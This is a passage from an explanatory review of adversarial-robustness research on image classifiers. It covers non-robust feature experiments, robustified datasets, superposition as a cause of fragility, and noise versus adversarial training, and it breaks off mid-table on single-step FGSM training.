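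3. Run 100 steps of PGD to find a perturbation of l2 length at most 0.5 that makes the network assign the image to t. Spread evenly, this is a change of about 2 levels out of 255 per colour value.
4. Store the perturbed image with the label t.

They then trained a new network on each set and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels. They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, using a budget of 3. This dataset contains larger photographs of animals in nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects.

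| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed target class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. In the random set, what a person sees in an image is unrelated to its label, and only the perturbation connects the image to its label. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also help classify unmodified photographs.

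The fixed set is a harder test, because a network could fit it perfectly by learning to label anything shaped like a dog a "frog". Such a network would get nearly every test photograph wrong. The trained network's predictions matched the true labels on 43.7% of test photographs and the shifted labels on 16.2%, so it had learned more from the faint perturbations than from the visible shapes.

As a control, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt both sets by attacking an adversarially trained network. Accuracy fell to 25.2% for the random set and 5.8% for the fixed set, and the network trained on the fixed set predicted the shifted label for 65.5% of test photographs. Perturbations of this size could not reverse the features the robust network used, so the new network learned the shapes instead.

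The relabelled sets support the premise of the low-variance explanation, that standard training relies on predictive features that an attacker can reverse, but they do not measure how much the images vary along those features. The impurity explanation could also account for the result, because in the sparse-coding model the dense mixture responds to nearly the same sum that determines the label. An attack along the mixture therefore also adds evidence for the attack's target class.

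These features offer another explanation of why attacks transfer between networks. If networks learn similar non-robust features, a change that fools one by reversing those features should fool the others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed set made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when given ordinary training instead.

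### Repetitions on CIFAR-10 and medical images

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Accuracy was 62.0% for the random set, close to the original result, and 33.4% for the fixed set, ten points below the original but still far above guessing.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, built random sets from five collections of medical images, with an l-infinity budget of 4/255. Networks trained on them did better than guessing on all five. On tissue slides the accuracy was 59.2%, where guessing gives 11%, and on chest X-rays for pneumonia it was 81.6%, where guessing gives 50%. (These figures average the accuracy over classes, because some classes are much larger than others.)

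Mouton and colleagues also found that adversarial training on the tissue slides lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 76.1% but raised accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images from 24.9% to 45.8%. Non-robust features therefore improve accuracy on images like the training images but can reduce it on others. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can mislead a standard network even on unmodified photographs, and that robust networks do better than standard ones on a set of ordinary test images.

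### Whether the perturbations contain robust features too

In August 2019 the journal Distill published other researchers' comments on these experiments, with replies by the original team. One comment, Goh's *Robust Feature Leakage*, raised the possibility that the perturbations in the random set contain faint traces of robust features.

*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains how this could happen. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can change it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature's average agreement with the label is zero before the attack and 0.1 after it, because every perturbation pushes the feature towards the assigned label. A network can learn from this small correlation and then apply it to real photographs, where the feature is at full strength. In the fixed set, every cat is labelled "dog" and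 every dog is labelled "cat", so the agreement is −1 before the attack and −0.9 after it. A network that relied on this feature would do worse on real photographs.

Goh measured the leakage using ten linear features that provably withstand small l2 perturbations. A linear classifier using only these features reached 23.5% accuracy on real photographs after training on the random set, compared with 6.8% after training on the fixed set. Some of the accuracy from the random set therefore comes from robust features, perhaps more than Goh measured, since the test used only linear features. Goh found no leakage in the fixed set and thought it plausible that non-robust features account for most of that set's result. Robust features may also explain some of the accuracy on the medical images, because Mouton and colleagues used only random target classes.

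Eric Wallace, another contributor to the discussion, suggested that the new network merely copies the old one by training on the old one's mistakes, which is called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the new network cannot be copying weights, since the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures. It may well be copying features, but they had already claimed this, and copied features would help on new photographs only if they predicted the labels there.

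### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples contain no usable features. Each step of the attack moves the image in a direction that lowers one network's loss for the target class and also lowers the average loss of ten other networks for the true class. At an l-infinity budget of 8/255, these attacks succeeded on the attacked network 98.6% of the time, but made a newly trained network predict the target class only 0.8% of the time. For ordinary PGD, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%.

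Nakkiran then built a fixed training set from each kind of attack. A network trained on the set from the new kind of attack agreed with the true labels on 2.5% of test photographs and with the shifted labels on 75.9%, so it had learned only the visible shapes. Crawford and colleagues confirmed this, finding 7.8% accuracy on the true labels.

Even the results for ordinary PGD differ from those of Ilyas and colleagues. Nakkiran's network agreed with the true labels on 23.7% of photographs and with the shifted labels on 40.4%, so it relied more on shapes than on perturbations, though non-robust features still contributed. Nakkiran used a smaller network and a different attack norm, and which kind of feature a network relies on more seems to depend on such details.

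Nakkiran also constructed a dataset with no direction that is both predictive and fragile. Each image is all white or all black, with random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier for this task can withstand an l-infinity attack of 0.9. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 images, and it was robust after a single pass through the data. But once it had fitted even the wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image.

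Adversarial training should still prevent this kind of fragility, although the low-variance explanation does not cover it because that explanation depends on useful features. Two images of the same colour differ by at most 0.2 in any pixel, so with ε = 0.1 the boxes around them always touch or overlap. If their labels differ, no network can classify every point in both boxes correctly, so it cannot fit the wrong labels by assigning them to small separate regions around individual images.

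Engstrom and colleagues welcomed Nakkiran's examples and replied that they had claimed only that repairing a network's accidental flaws would not be enough to make it robust, because the useful non-robust features would remain. They had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, so Nakkiran's results don't contradict them. The results also strengthen the link between useful features and transfer, since other networks learn nothing from training on attacks that don't transfer to them.

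Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each kind of attack is. For every attacked network, they trained four more of the same design from different random starting weights. They measured how far an attack moved the average output of these four, as a fraction of the typical distance between outputs for clean images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the other networks produce outputs typical of the new class, and a score near 0 means that the attack exploits a flaw specific to the attacked network.

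Against a standard CIFAR-10 network, 39.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 at a budget of 3/255, but only 0.2% did at 8/255. So attacks with small budgets often exploit accidental flaws, while at 8/255, the budget most studies use, PGD almost always reverses shared features. Adversarial training protected against both kinds of attack. It roughly quadrupled the average l-infinity perturbation needed to reverse shared features, from 0.013 to 0.051.

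They compared this with sharpness-aware minimisation, which perturbs the weights during training instead of the inputs. At a budget of 3/255, this method cut the share of attacks that exploited one network's flaws from 39.6% to 16.2%, but the perturbation needed to reverse shared features stayed at 0.013. Making the loss less sensitive to the weights therefore did not reproduce the main effect of adversarial training.

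### Whether other learning methods use the same features

If non-robust features are real properties of photographs, one might expect any good learning method to benefit from them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with three methods that learn without labels: contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of the same image; masked image modelling, which fills in missing patches; and diffusion models, which remove noise. The researchers used networks trained with labels to make robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, applied each method to both, and trained a linear classifier on the features it learned.

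Li, Wang and colleagues expressed each accuracy as a fraction of what the same method achieves on natural images. Across the four methods, which included training with labels, the lowest fraction was 0.79 for the robust version and 0.31 for the non-robust version. Non-robust features taken from a contrastive network showed the reverse pattern, giving 60.0% accuracy with contrastive learning but only 18.7% when a network trained on them with labels. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a learning method and not truly useful.

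This is a fair objection to the idea that non-robust features describe what is in a picture. It is a weaker objection to the explanation of adversarial training, which only has to explain why classifiers that learn from labels are fragile. A faint pattern that predicts the label is useful to such a classifier, but training without labels does much less to encourage learning that pattern.

### Removing non-robust features from the images

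Ilyas and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, building a "robustified" training set that should contain only robust features.

1. Train a network adversarially on CIFAR-10, with an l2 budget of 0.5. Let g(x) be the list of activations in its last layer before the class scores.
2. For each training image x with label y, pick another training image at random, whatever its class, as a starting point.
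3. Change the pixels of the starting image by 1,000 gradient steps so that its activations come as close as possible to g(x), keeping every pixel value valid.
4. Store the result with the label y.

The features that the robust network uses should then predict the label as well as before. All other features should keep their values from the starting image, which is unrelated to the label, so a new network cannot use them to predict the label. This assumes that matching the activations does not change the other features, which the researchers could not check directly.

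As a control, they followed the same steps with a standard network in place of the robust one. They tested all the networks against l2 PGD attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, on original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Standard, on the control set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Standard, on the robustified set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
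| Adversarial, on original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Starting from random noise instead of another image gave similar results, with 29.4% robust accuracy at ε = 0.5. Networks with other architectures also became robust, so the images do not simply encode one network's weights.

Standard training can therefore produce some robustness if the data leave out enough information. Engstrom and colleagues also concluded that no ingredient of standard training, such as the architecture or the optimiser, makes networks fragile on every dataset, because the same ingredients produced a more robust network from this dataset.

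The experiment shows that training on the modified data can give another network some of the robustness of the features that an adversarially trained network has learned. It does not show how adversarial training found those features, because the information kept in the data was selected using a network that had already learned them.

The network trained on the robustified set was also much less robust on images outside that set. At ε = 0.25, its robust accuracy was 77.3% on its own training images, 62.5% on new images altered in the same way, and 48.3% on ordinary test photographs. About half of the drop is a failure to generalise to new images, and the other half comes from the difference between altered and ordinary images.

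Crawford and colleagues found a steeper loss of robustness in a version of the experiment for l-infinity attacks. Standard training on their robustified set gave 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 83.2% and 61.6% for adversarial training. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 also changed the outputs of other networks trained on the same set, so they were not exploiting accidental flaws in one network. When they used the network trained on this set to build a second robustified set, the images looked like their starting images, as they do when the source is a standard network.

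They concluded that non-robust features had re-emerged. A robust feature may be a combination of many smaller patterns, some of them fragile, and a network given standard training on the robustified images can learn the fragile ones separately. If so, choosing the right images is not enough to make a network robust, because the training procedure also affects which features it extracts from them.

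### Robustness that disappears under stronger attacks

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, questioned whether the robustness was real. They used AutoAttack, the combination of four attacks that the network from Mądry's group had largely withstood, to test networks trained on robustified data.

They also designed a dataset without using an adversarially trained network. They used the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a very wide network as a model with fixed features, because a formula gives its predictions directly from the training data. Their algorithm repeatedly attacks a batch of images using the kernel classifier fitted to the current dataset, then adjusts the dataset's pixels and labels to lower the loss on the attacked batch. They hoped that any network could later become robust through standard training on the resulting dataset.

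The table gives their results for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, on the robustified set | 59.2% | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| Standard, on the set designed with a kernel | 72.1% | 67.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

Against PGD alone, the network trained on the designed dataset was more than twice as robust as an adversarially trained one, but AutoAttack fooled it on every image. Tsilivis and colleagues traced this to gradient masking. The networks gave almost all their probability to one class, even when they were wrong. When such a network classifies an image correctly, its cross-entropy loss is almost exactly zero and nearly flat, so PGD gets no useful direction. AutoAttack includes one attack whose loss does not depend on the scale of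 the scores and another that needs no gradients, and both succeeded.

The comparison put the original dataset at some disadvantage, because Tsilivis and colleagues trained without the usual data augmentation, which randomly shifts and flips the training images. Li, Wang and colleagues trained on an l2 version of the robustified set and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at ε = 0.5. They obtained 8.2% without augmentation and 19.5% with it. Ilyas and colleagues had reported 21.9% under PGD, a weaker attack, at the same budget, so most of the robustness they reported remains under AutoAttack. Even 21.9% is less than a third of what adversarial training achieves.

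When Li, Wang and colleagues applied the methods that learn without labels to a robustified dataset, almost all of the robustness disappeared. The lowest robust accuracy among these methods was 0.23% at an l-infinity budget of 4/255.

Tsilivis and colleagues left open why optimising the data gives false robustness while optimising the weights gives real robustness. One likely reason is that adversarial training attacks the current network at every step. If training masks the network's gradients or makes it rely on a new fragile feature, later attacks can often expose the weakness, and training on them can correct it. A finished dataset contains only the results of attacks on another model, and standard training on it never attacks the new network.

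### Small datasets designed for robustness

More recent attempts use dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a small set of synthetic images. *DD-RobustBench* (2024) reports that networks trained on distilled images are more robust than those trained on the originals, and that smaller distilled sets give more robustness. Tsilivis and colleagues had earlier found that smaller sets gave more robustness for a kernel classifier under a one-step gradient attack, but robust accuracy was too low to matter, at 2.5% for 1,000 images and 0.1% for 10,000.

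Other methods aim for robustness directly. *Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization* (2024) bounds the loss under attack in terms of the loss's curvature, and penalizes that curvature while generating the synthetic images. *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories* (2025) runs adversarial training first, records how the weights change, and designs images on which standard training follows a similar path, so adversarial training is needed only to create the dataset.

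*Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that also generates attacks while it designs the images, and concentrates on attacks that change the classifier's answer or come closest to doing so. Across six attacks, it improved robust accuracy by an average of 2.8% over earlier methods of this kind. The paper still lists evaluation with strong, standard attacks among the field's open problems, along with the computation needed to generate attacks during the design.

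## Experiments on features that share neurons

Changing the training data can show which patterns a network learns from, but not how the network stores them. A layer of 20 neurons can represent more than 20 features if the features share neurons. On one account, attackers exploit this sharing, and adversarial training works by reducing it.

In this research, a feature is a property of the input that a layer represents as a direction in its activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small networks learn to represent more features than they have dimensions. The paper called this superposition and suggested a link to adversarial examples. *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019) had already argued that compression by itself makes classifiers fragile.

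### Three features in two dimensions

A two-dimensional layer has room for only two directions at right angles, so if it represents three features, some of their directions must overlap. Suppose feature 1 has direction (1, 0), feature 2 has (0, 1) and feature 3 has (0.71, −0.71). The layer multiplies each direction by its feature's value and adds the results. To read a feature back, the network takes the inner product of this sum with the feature's direction.

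If only feature 3 is active, with a value of 1, the three readouts are 0.71, −0.71 and 1. The first two should be zero, and this error is called interference. A classifier that picks the largest readout still gets the right answer, as it does whenever only one feature is active. Superposition therefore causes few misclassifications if the features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs.

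An attacker can exploit the overlap by changing all the features at once. Suppose the values are 0.6, 0.8 and 0, so the correct answer is 2. The first two readouts are also 0.6 and 0.8, so the network answers correctly. A perturbation of l2 length 0.12 can change the values to 0.66, 0.74 and 0.085. Feature 2 is still the largest, but the first two readouts are now 0.72 and 0.68, so the network answers 1. Half of the perturbation's squared length comes from the change in feature 3, which doesn't affect which of the other two features is larger. In three dimensions, with no overlap, the readouts would equal the values and the answer would still be right.

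With more features, each overlap can be smaller, but an attacker has more of them to exploit. If 100 features of length 1 are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, each overlaps with each of the other 99 by about 0.2. A perturbation of length 0.5 that targets one feature changes each of the others by only about 0.045, and each of these changes moves the target's readout by about 0.009. Together they move it by 0.89. The change in the target feature itself adds 0.22, for a total of 1.12, compared with 0.5 if there were no overlap. For evenly spread features, overlap multiplies the perturbation's effect by the square root of the number of features per dimension, here √5, or about 2.2.

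Networks can suppress ordinary interference with a threshold. A threshold of 0.2 would cancel the effect of one other active feature but let through most of this attack. The attack on dense mixtures in hidden weights adds up small changes in the same way, although that model's layer has room to keep every feature separate.

### Networks that reconstruct their inputs

Elhage and colleagues studied networks that compress a list of features into a smaller hidden layer and then try to reconstruct the list. As the features became sparser, the networks packed more of them into each dimension. Vulnerability to attacks that changed the input by up to 10% of the average input length rose more than threefold and closely followed the number of features per dimension. On very sparse inputs, gradient masking kept gradient descent from finding effective attacks, so the researchers calculated the perturbations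 from the weights.

"Toy Models of Superposition" also reports a brief experiment with adversarial training. The training reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks with a norm 80% as large as the input's. The researchers were reluctant to guess how much of the fragility of real networks comes from superposition.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained 30 networks to compress 100 features x into 20 hidden values h = Wx and reconstruct them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), with squared error as the loss. They varied the probability that a feature is active from 100% down to 10%. Superposition and vulnerability again rose together, with a correlation of about 0.99 for attacks calculated from the weights.

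They then trained new networks with equal weight on clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks were less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension. The average interference between different features was about twice as high in a standard network as in a robust one. They concluded that superposition and robustness affect each other.

The second conclusion depends on the measure of superposition, which estimates the number of features per dimension by adding up the squared weights and dividing by the size of the hidden layer. This works if every represented feature has a length of about one. But Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that rescaling the weights changes the result. Multiplying all the weights by 0.71 roughly halves both this measure and every overlap, without removing any features or changing the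 angle between any two features.

Adversarial training shrinks the weights of linear models, and Gorton and Lewis found that their robust networks arranged features in much the same way as the standard ones. Shrinkage is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because a network that halved its outputs would reconstruct clean inputs badly. But the measurements do not distinguish the effect of smaller weights from the effect of fewer features.

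The amount of superposition also did not fully determine vulnerability. Vulnerability dipped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and robust networks were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted. Gorton and Lewis suggest that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others.

### Attacks calculated from the overlaps

A network that reconstructs its input has no decision boundary, so an attack can only increase its error. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied a toy classifier instead. Each class has its own group of inputs, and the correct answer is the class whose inputs have the largest total. The network compresses all the inputs into m dimensions and computes a score for each of k classes. An attack succeeds only if it changes the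 network's answer without changing which total is largest.

For this network, a formula gives the l2 perturbation that most raises one class's score relative to another's. This perturbation changes each input in proportion to the inner product between that input's direction and the difference between the two classes' directions. In the example with three features, an attack that favours class 1 over class 2 changes the inputs in the proportions 1, −1 and 1.41. The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the formula's predictions, compared with zero for random directions.

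When the hidden layer had one dimension per class, the network learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. This result is the best evidence that overlap can cause fragility. However, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, removing the overlap required a wider layer. The test therefore does not show what would happen if a layer of the same size represented the same features with less overlap.

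In another test, Stevinson and colleagues kept the width fixed and added classes. The table gives robust accuracy at ε = 0.2.

| Width of the hidden layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Part of this fall may come from the task itself, because with more classes the two largest totals tend to be closer together.

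The arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. If feature 3 in the example pointed halfway between the other two, at (0.71, 0.71), the best attack for favouring class 1 over class 2 would leave feature 3 unchanged. Differences in arrangement may explain why some attacks transfer between networks and others don't. When Stevinson and colleagues made the inputs independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Transfer rose to 98% when correlations between the inputs made every network arrange its features in nearly the same way.

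### Features designed to be fragile

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposed that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, leaving fewer to fit into the same space. The experiments used the same 100-feature reconstruction network as Gorton and Lewis, and counted a feature as dropped if its weight vector was shorter than 0.01. Adversarially trained networks dropped more features than standard ones at all four sparsity levels, which ranged from 78% to 90%.

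To identify the dropped features, Elimadi multiplied 30 randomly chosen features by 6.0, calling them robust, and the other 70 by 0.2, calling them non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every sparsity level, while standard training dropped none at the two highest levels.

The match is striking, but the design nearly guarantees that the non-robust features are the easiest to give up. Each has 1/900 of the variance of a robust feature, and all 70 together account for only about 0.3% of the total variance. At 90% sparsity, an active non-robust feature has a value of about 0.19 and an active robust one about 5.7. The attacker's budget is about 0.9, enough to move a non-robust feature by almost five times its active value but a robust one by less than a sixth of its active value. The low-variance explanation therefore applies here too, and it doesn't require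 the features to overlap.

These features are also only analogous to the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues define, because the reconstruction task has no labels for them to predict. Elimadi acknowledges that the task only approximates that definition.

Elimadi also argues that the dropped features were the ones that interfered most, but the paper's definition of interference does not support this comparison. The definition sums the rows of WWᵀ, a 20 × 20 matrix with one row for each hidden unit. The overlaps between the 100 features are in WᵀW, so a row sum of WWᵀ does not measure the interference of any feature. This may be only a notation error, because the text describes comparing the columns of W, which do correspond to features.

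Even with the right matrix, high interference after normalisation can't show that a feature was dropped because of interference. Elimadi normalises W before measuring interference, which magnifies whatever little training has left of a dropped feature's weight vector. In the network itself, a vector shorter than 0.01 causes almost no interference.

The choice of sparsity levels also limits the result, because Elimadi selected the range in which adversarial training consistently dropped more features than standard training. At 70% sparsity or below, both kinds of network dropped most features, and at 98% or above, both kept them all.

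### Indirect measurements in larger networks

Researchers don't know in advance which features an image network represents, so they estimate them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of candidate features, using only a few at a time. Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on ResNet18 networks that had learned to classify ImageNet photographs under l2 attacks of different sizes. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

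Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition, since a layer with fewer overlapping features should be easier to reconstruct, and wrote that they could think of no other explanation. A later experiment, reported in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026), suggests one. Adversarial training of the language model GPT-2 Small lowered an autoencoder's reconstruction error by 2.65%, and stronger adversarial training also concentrated the activations' variance in fewer directions. Such activations are easier to compress whether or not the underlying features overlap.

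Gorton and Lewis also found that PGD attacks raised the average number of active autoencoder features in the last stage of ResNet18 from 126 to 351. Interference would have this effect, since it activates features that are not present in the image. But an autoencoder might also need more features to describe any unfamiliar pattern of activations.

Bereska and colleagues measured superposition differently and got a different result. They calculated each autoencoder feature's share pᵢ of the total activation and defined the effective number of features as e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ is the entropy of the shares. Four features with equal shares have an effective number of 4, while four with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an effective number of about 2.6. Their measure of superposition is the effective number of features divided by the number of neurons.

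Adversarial training did not always lower this number, as it should if superposition were the general cause of fragility. In small networks trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST images, adversarial training as much as doubled the number when there were two classes to distinguish, but reduced it by up to 60% when there were ten. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers but grew as much as fourfold in the deeper ones. This growth disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide. Bereska and colleagues concluded that networks with spare capacity can become robust by adding features, while networks without it have to remove some.

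Bereska and colleagues' results suggest that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition, but their measure does not capture overlap between features directly. A network that used the same four features more evenly would count as having more features, even if the angles between them stayed the same. The estimates also depend on how well the autoencoder recovers the features, and Bereska and colleagues recommend using them only for comparisons. The two ResNet results could both be correct, because one measures how easy the activations are to compress and the other measures how evenly the network uses its features.

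### Whether overlap causes the fragility

A classifier can be fragile without superposition. The linear classifier for two Gaussian classes has a separate weight for each of its two inputs, so no features share a dimension, yet standard training still makes it fragile and adversarial training makes it more robust. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for fragility.

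Their experiments on photographs suggest that overlap can determine which perturbation an attacker finds without determining how vulnerable the network is. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the class scores. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between class directions were good predictors of how an attack would affect the other classes' scores (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, and the average overlap fell from 0.61 to 0.12.

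Robust accuracy at a budget of 2/255 hardly changed, from 11.5% with two dimensions to 13.8% with ten, although clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Stevinson and colleagues argue from these figures that the vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity, since accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose along with clean accuracy. But removing most of the overlap from the last layer also did almost nothing to protect the network. Overlap in earlier layers might still matter, but these experiments did not measure it.

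The expected effect within a single layer is also modest. ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 dimensions. If the class directions were evenly spread, overlap would multiply the attacker's effect on a class score by √(1,000/512), or about 1.4. Gorton and Lewis argue that the damage accumulates across layers because false activations in one layer become inputs to the next, but they did not measure how much this adds.

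Alternatively, lower superposition may be mostly a by-product. If adversarial training makes a network abandon features that an attacker can easily reverse, fewer features remain to overlap. Elimadi's toy experiments fit this sequence better than one in which the network reduces overlap first. Overlap could still make the remaining features more fragile than they would be without it, as it does in the toy classifier.

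To separate the two explanations in a real network, researchers would have to change how much its features overlap while keeping the features and layer widths the same. Gorton and Lewis had no way to do this, and Shi and colleagues consider it unresolved how often overlap makes deep networks vulnerable. *Beyond Interpretability* (2024) reports that networks whose neurons respond to single concepts do better on several robustness tests, including fine-tuning on few examples, but resistance to overfitting is different from resistance to an attacker.

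A simpler test would be to widen the hidden layer in Elimadi's toy model from 20 units, the only size used, to 100, so that each feature could have its own dimension. If adversarial training still dropped the 70 weak features, overlap between features could not be the reason.

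## Experiments that replace the worst-case attack with something simpler

Another way to test the explanations is to replace the attack used in training. For example, if PGD works only because it smooths the loss, a procedure that takes less compute but smooths the loss equally well should make a network equally robust. Researchers have tried random noise, single-step attacks, and penalties that involve no attack.

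### Random noise

A random perturbation is much weaker than the worst one of the same size. For a linear score w·x, the worst l2 perturbation of length ε moves the score by ε‖w‖₂. A random perturbation of that length is nearly at right angles to w, so it typically moves the score by only ε‖w‖₂/√d, where d is the number of inputs. For CIFAR-10 images, √d is about 55. In an l-infinity box, the worst perturbation moves the score by ε‖w‖₁, while moving each input up or down by ε at random typically changes the score by ε‖w‖₂. The ratio is again √d if all the weights have the same size, but it is 1 if only one input has a nonzero weight.

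Stronger noise can have the same effect as the worst-case attack. In the model with two Gaussian classes, both make the same directions useless. Adding independent noise of variance τ to every input changes the covariance from Σ to Σ + τI, so standard training on the noisy data gives the weights (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ. This is Kumano's formula for the most robust classifier under l2 attacks. In the worked example, an attacker with ε = 0.25 corresponds to τ = 0.19, or noise with a standard deviation of 0.44 on each axis.

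But the noise must be far longer than the attack. If we gave the example 3,070 more inputs unrelated to the class, the attack's length would still be limited to 0.25, while the noise would typically have a length of 24. A linear classifier can ignore noise in inputs it gives no weight, while an image network has to compute its features from the noisy pixels.

The equivalence also fails for networks because their scores are not linear. Noise with a typical length of 24 almost always has a length between 23 and 25, so training would hardly ever sample a point 0.25 away from an image. Even at the distances it does sample, training lowers only the average loss, and a network can have a low average loss while failing on rare perturbations.

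### Whether noise has the same side effects

Adversarially trained networks can fit their training images almost perfectly and still misclassify many new ones, even without an attack. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, used this gap to test simplified models of adversarial training. They split the training images into two halves, trained a network on each, and divided the squared error on new images into bias, which is the squared error of the average prediction, and variance, which measures how much the predictions depend on the training images. Suppose the two networks give an image's correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The average of 0.7 is 0.3 below the target of 1, so the bias is 0.3² = 0.09. Each network differs from the average by 0.2, so the variance is 0.2² = 0.04.

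On photographs, bias rose steadily with the training ε and accounted for most of the error. Variance rose and then fell, peaking near the ε at which the network could no longer fit all the attacked training images. Yu and colleagues then checked which simpler settings produced the same pattern.

| Training | Bias as the perturbation grows | Variance as the perturbation grows |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, on photographs | Rises | Rises, then falls |
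| Fresh Gaussian noise in every batch, on photographs | Rises | Rises, then falls |
| Gaussian noise added once before training, on photographs | Rises | Rises |
| Adversarial, two classes of points in 2 dimensions | Rises | Rises |
| Adversarial, two classes of points in 20 dimensions | Rises | Rises, then falls |
| Adversarial, linear model on two Gaussian classes | Dips slightly, then rises | Rises, then falls |

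Yu and colleagues concluded that the pattern requires many dimensions and perturbations that keep changing, but does not require a non-linear model or an attack that adapts to the network. The two-dimensional result is evidence against a popular picture in which the boundary has to wind between boxes drawn around the training points. Mądry and colleagues also used this picture, and if it were right, variance would keep rising with ε.

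The test measures error on clean images, so it does not show that fresh noise protects a network against attacks. A model can also pass the test without explaining robustness. The two Gaussian classes in the test had the same variance in every direction, and standard training on such classes already gives the classifier most robust to l2 attacks if there is enough data.

### Adversarial training as sampling

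Noise training and adversarial training differ in how they choose perturbations. In work separate from their criticism of the adversarial objective, Robey and colleagues showed that adversarial training amounts to sampling perturbations from a particular distribution. This result builds on the fact that, for a fixed network, the highest loss in the ball equals the highest average loss under any distribution over the ball, because a distribution can put all its probability on the worst perturbation.

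To get a less extreme distribution, we can charge for concentration. Let λ(δ) be the probability density of perturbation δ, and maximise the average loss minus c/2 times the integral of λ². Setting the derivative to zero gives

λ(δ) = max(0, L(δ) − γ)/c,

where L(δ) is the loss at δ and γ is the threshold that makes the total probability equal to one. Only perturbations whose loss exceeds the threshold have any probability, and the probability grows with the loss.

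Suppose five possible perturbations have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 1.0 and 2.0. With c = 2, the threshold is 0.5, and the last two perturbations have probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. The average loss is 1.75, compared with 0.72 if all five are equally likely. As c approaches zero, all the probability moves to the worst perturbation, and as c grows, the distribution approaches uniform noise.

Random sampling would almost never find a perturbation in the high-loss part of the ball. For a linear score with 3,072 inputs, fewer than one in 10¹⁹⁰ random perturbations of a fixed length moves the score even half as far as the worst perturbation of that length. A practical method therefore has to follow the gradient. Because the loss depends on the weights, the distribution of high-loss perturbations changes as the network learns.

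### Attacks with a single step

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in 2014. It follows the gradient with the least computation, calculating it once and moving every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Training against FGSM had a poor reputation, partly because Mądry and colleagues had found that such training gave no robustness to PGD on CIFAR-10.

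Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that adversarial training with a single-step attack (FGSM) can work if each attack starts from a random point in the box of allowed perturbations. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and tested it against PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
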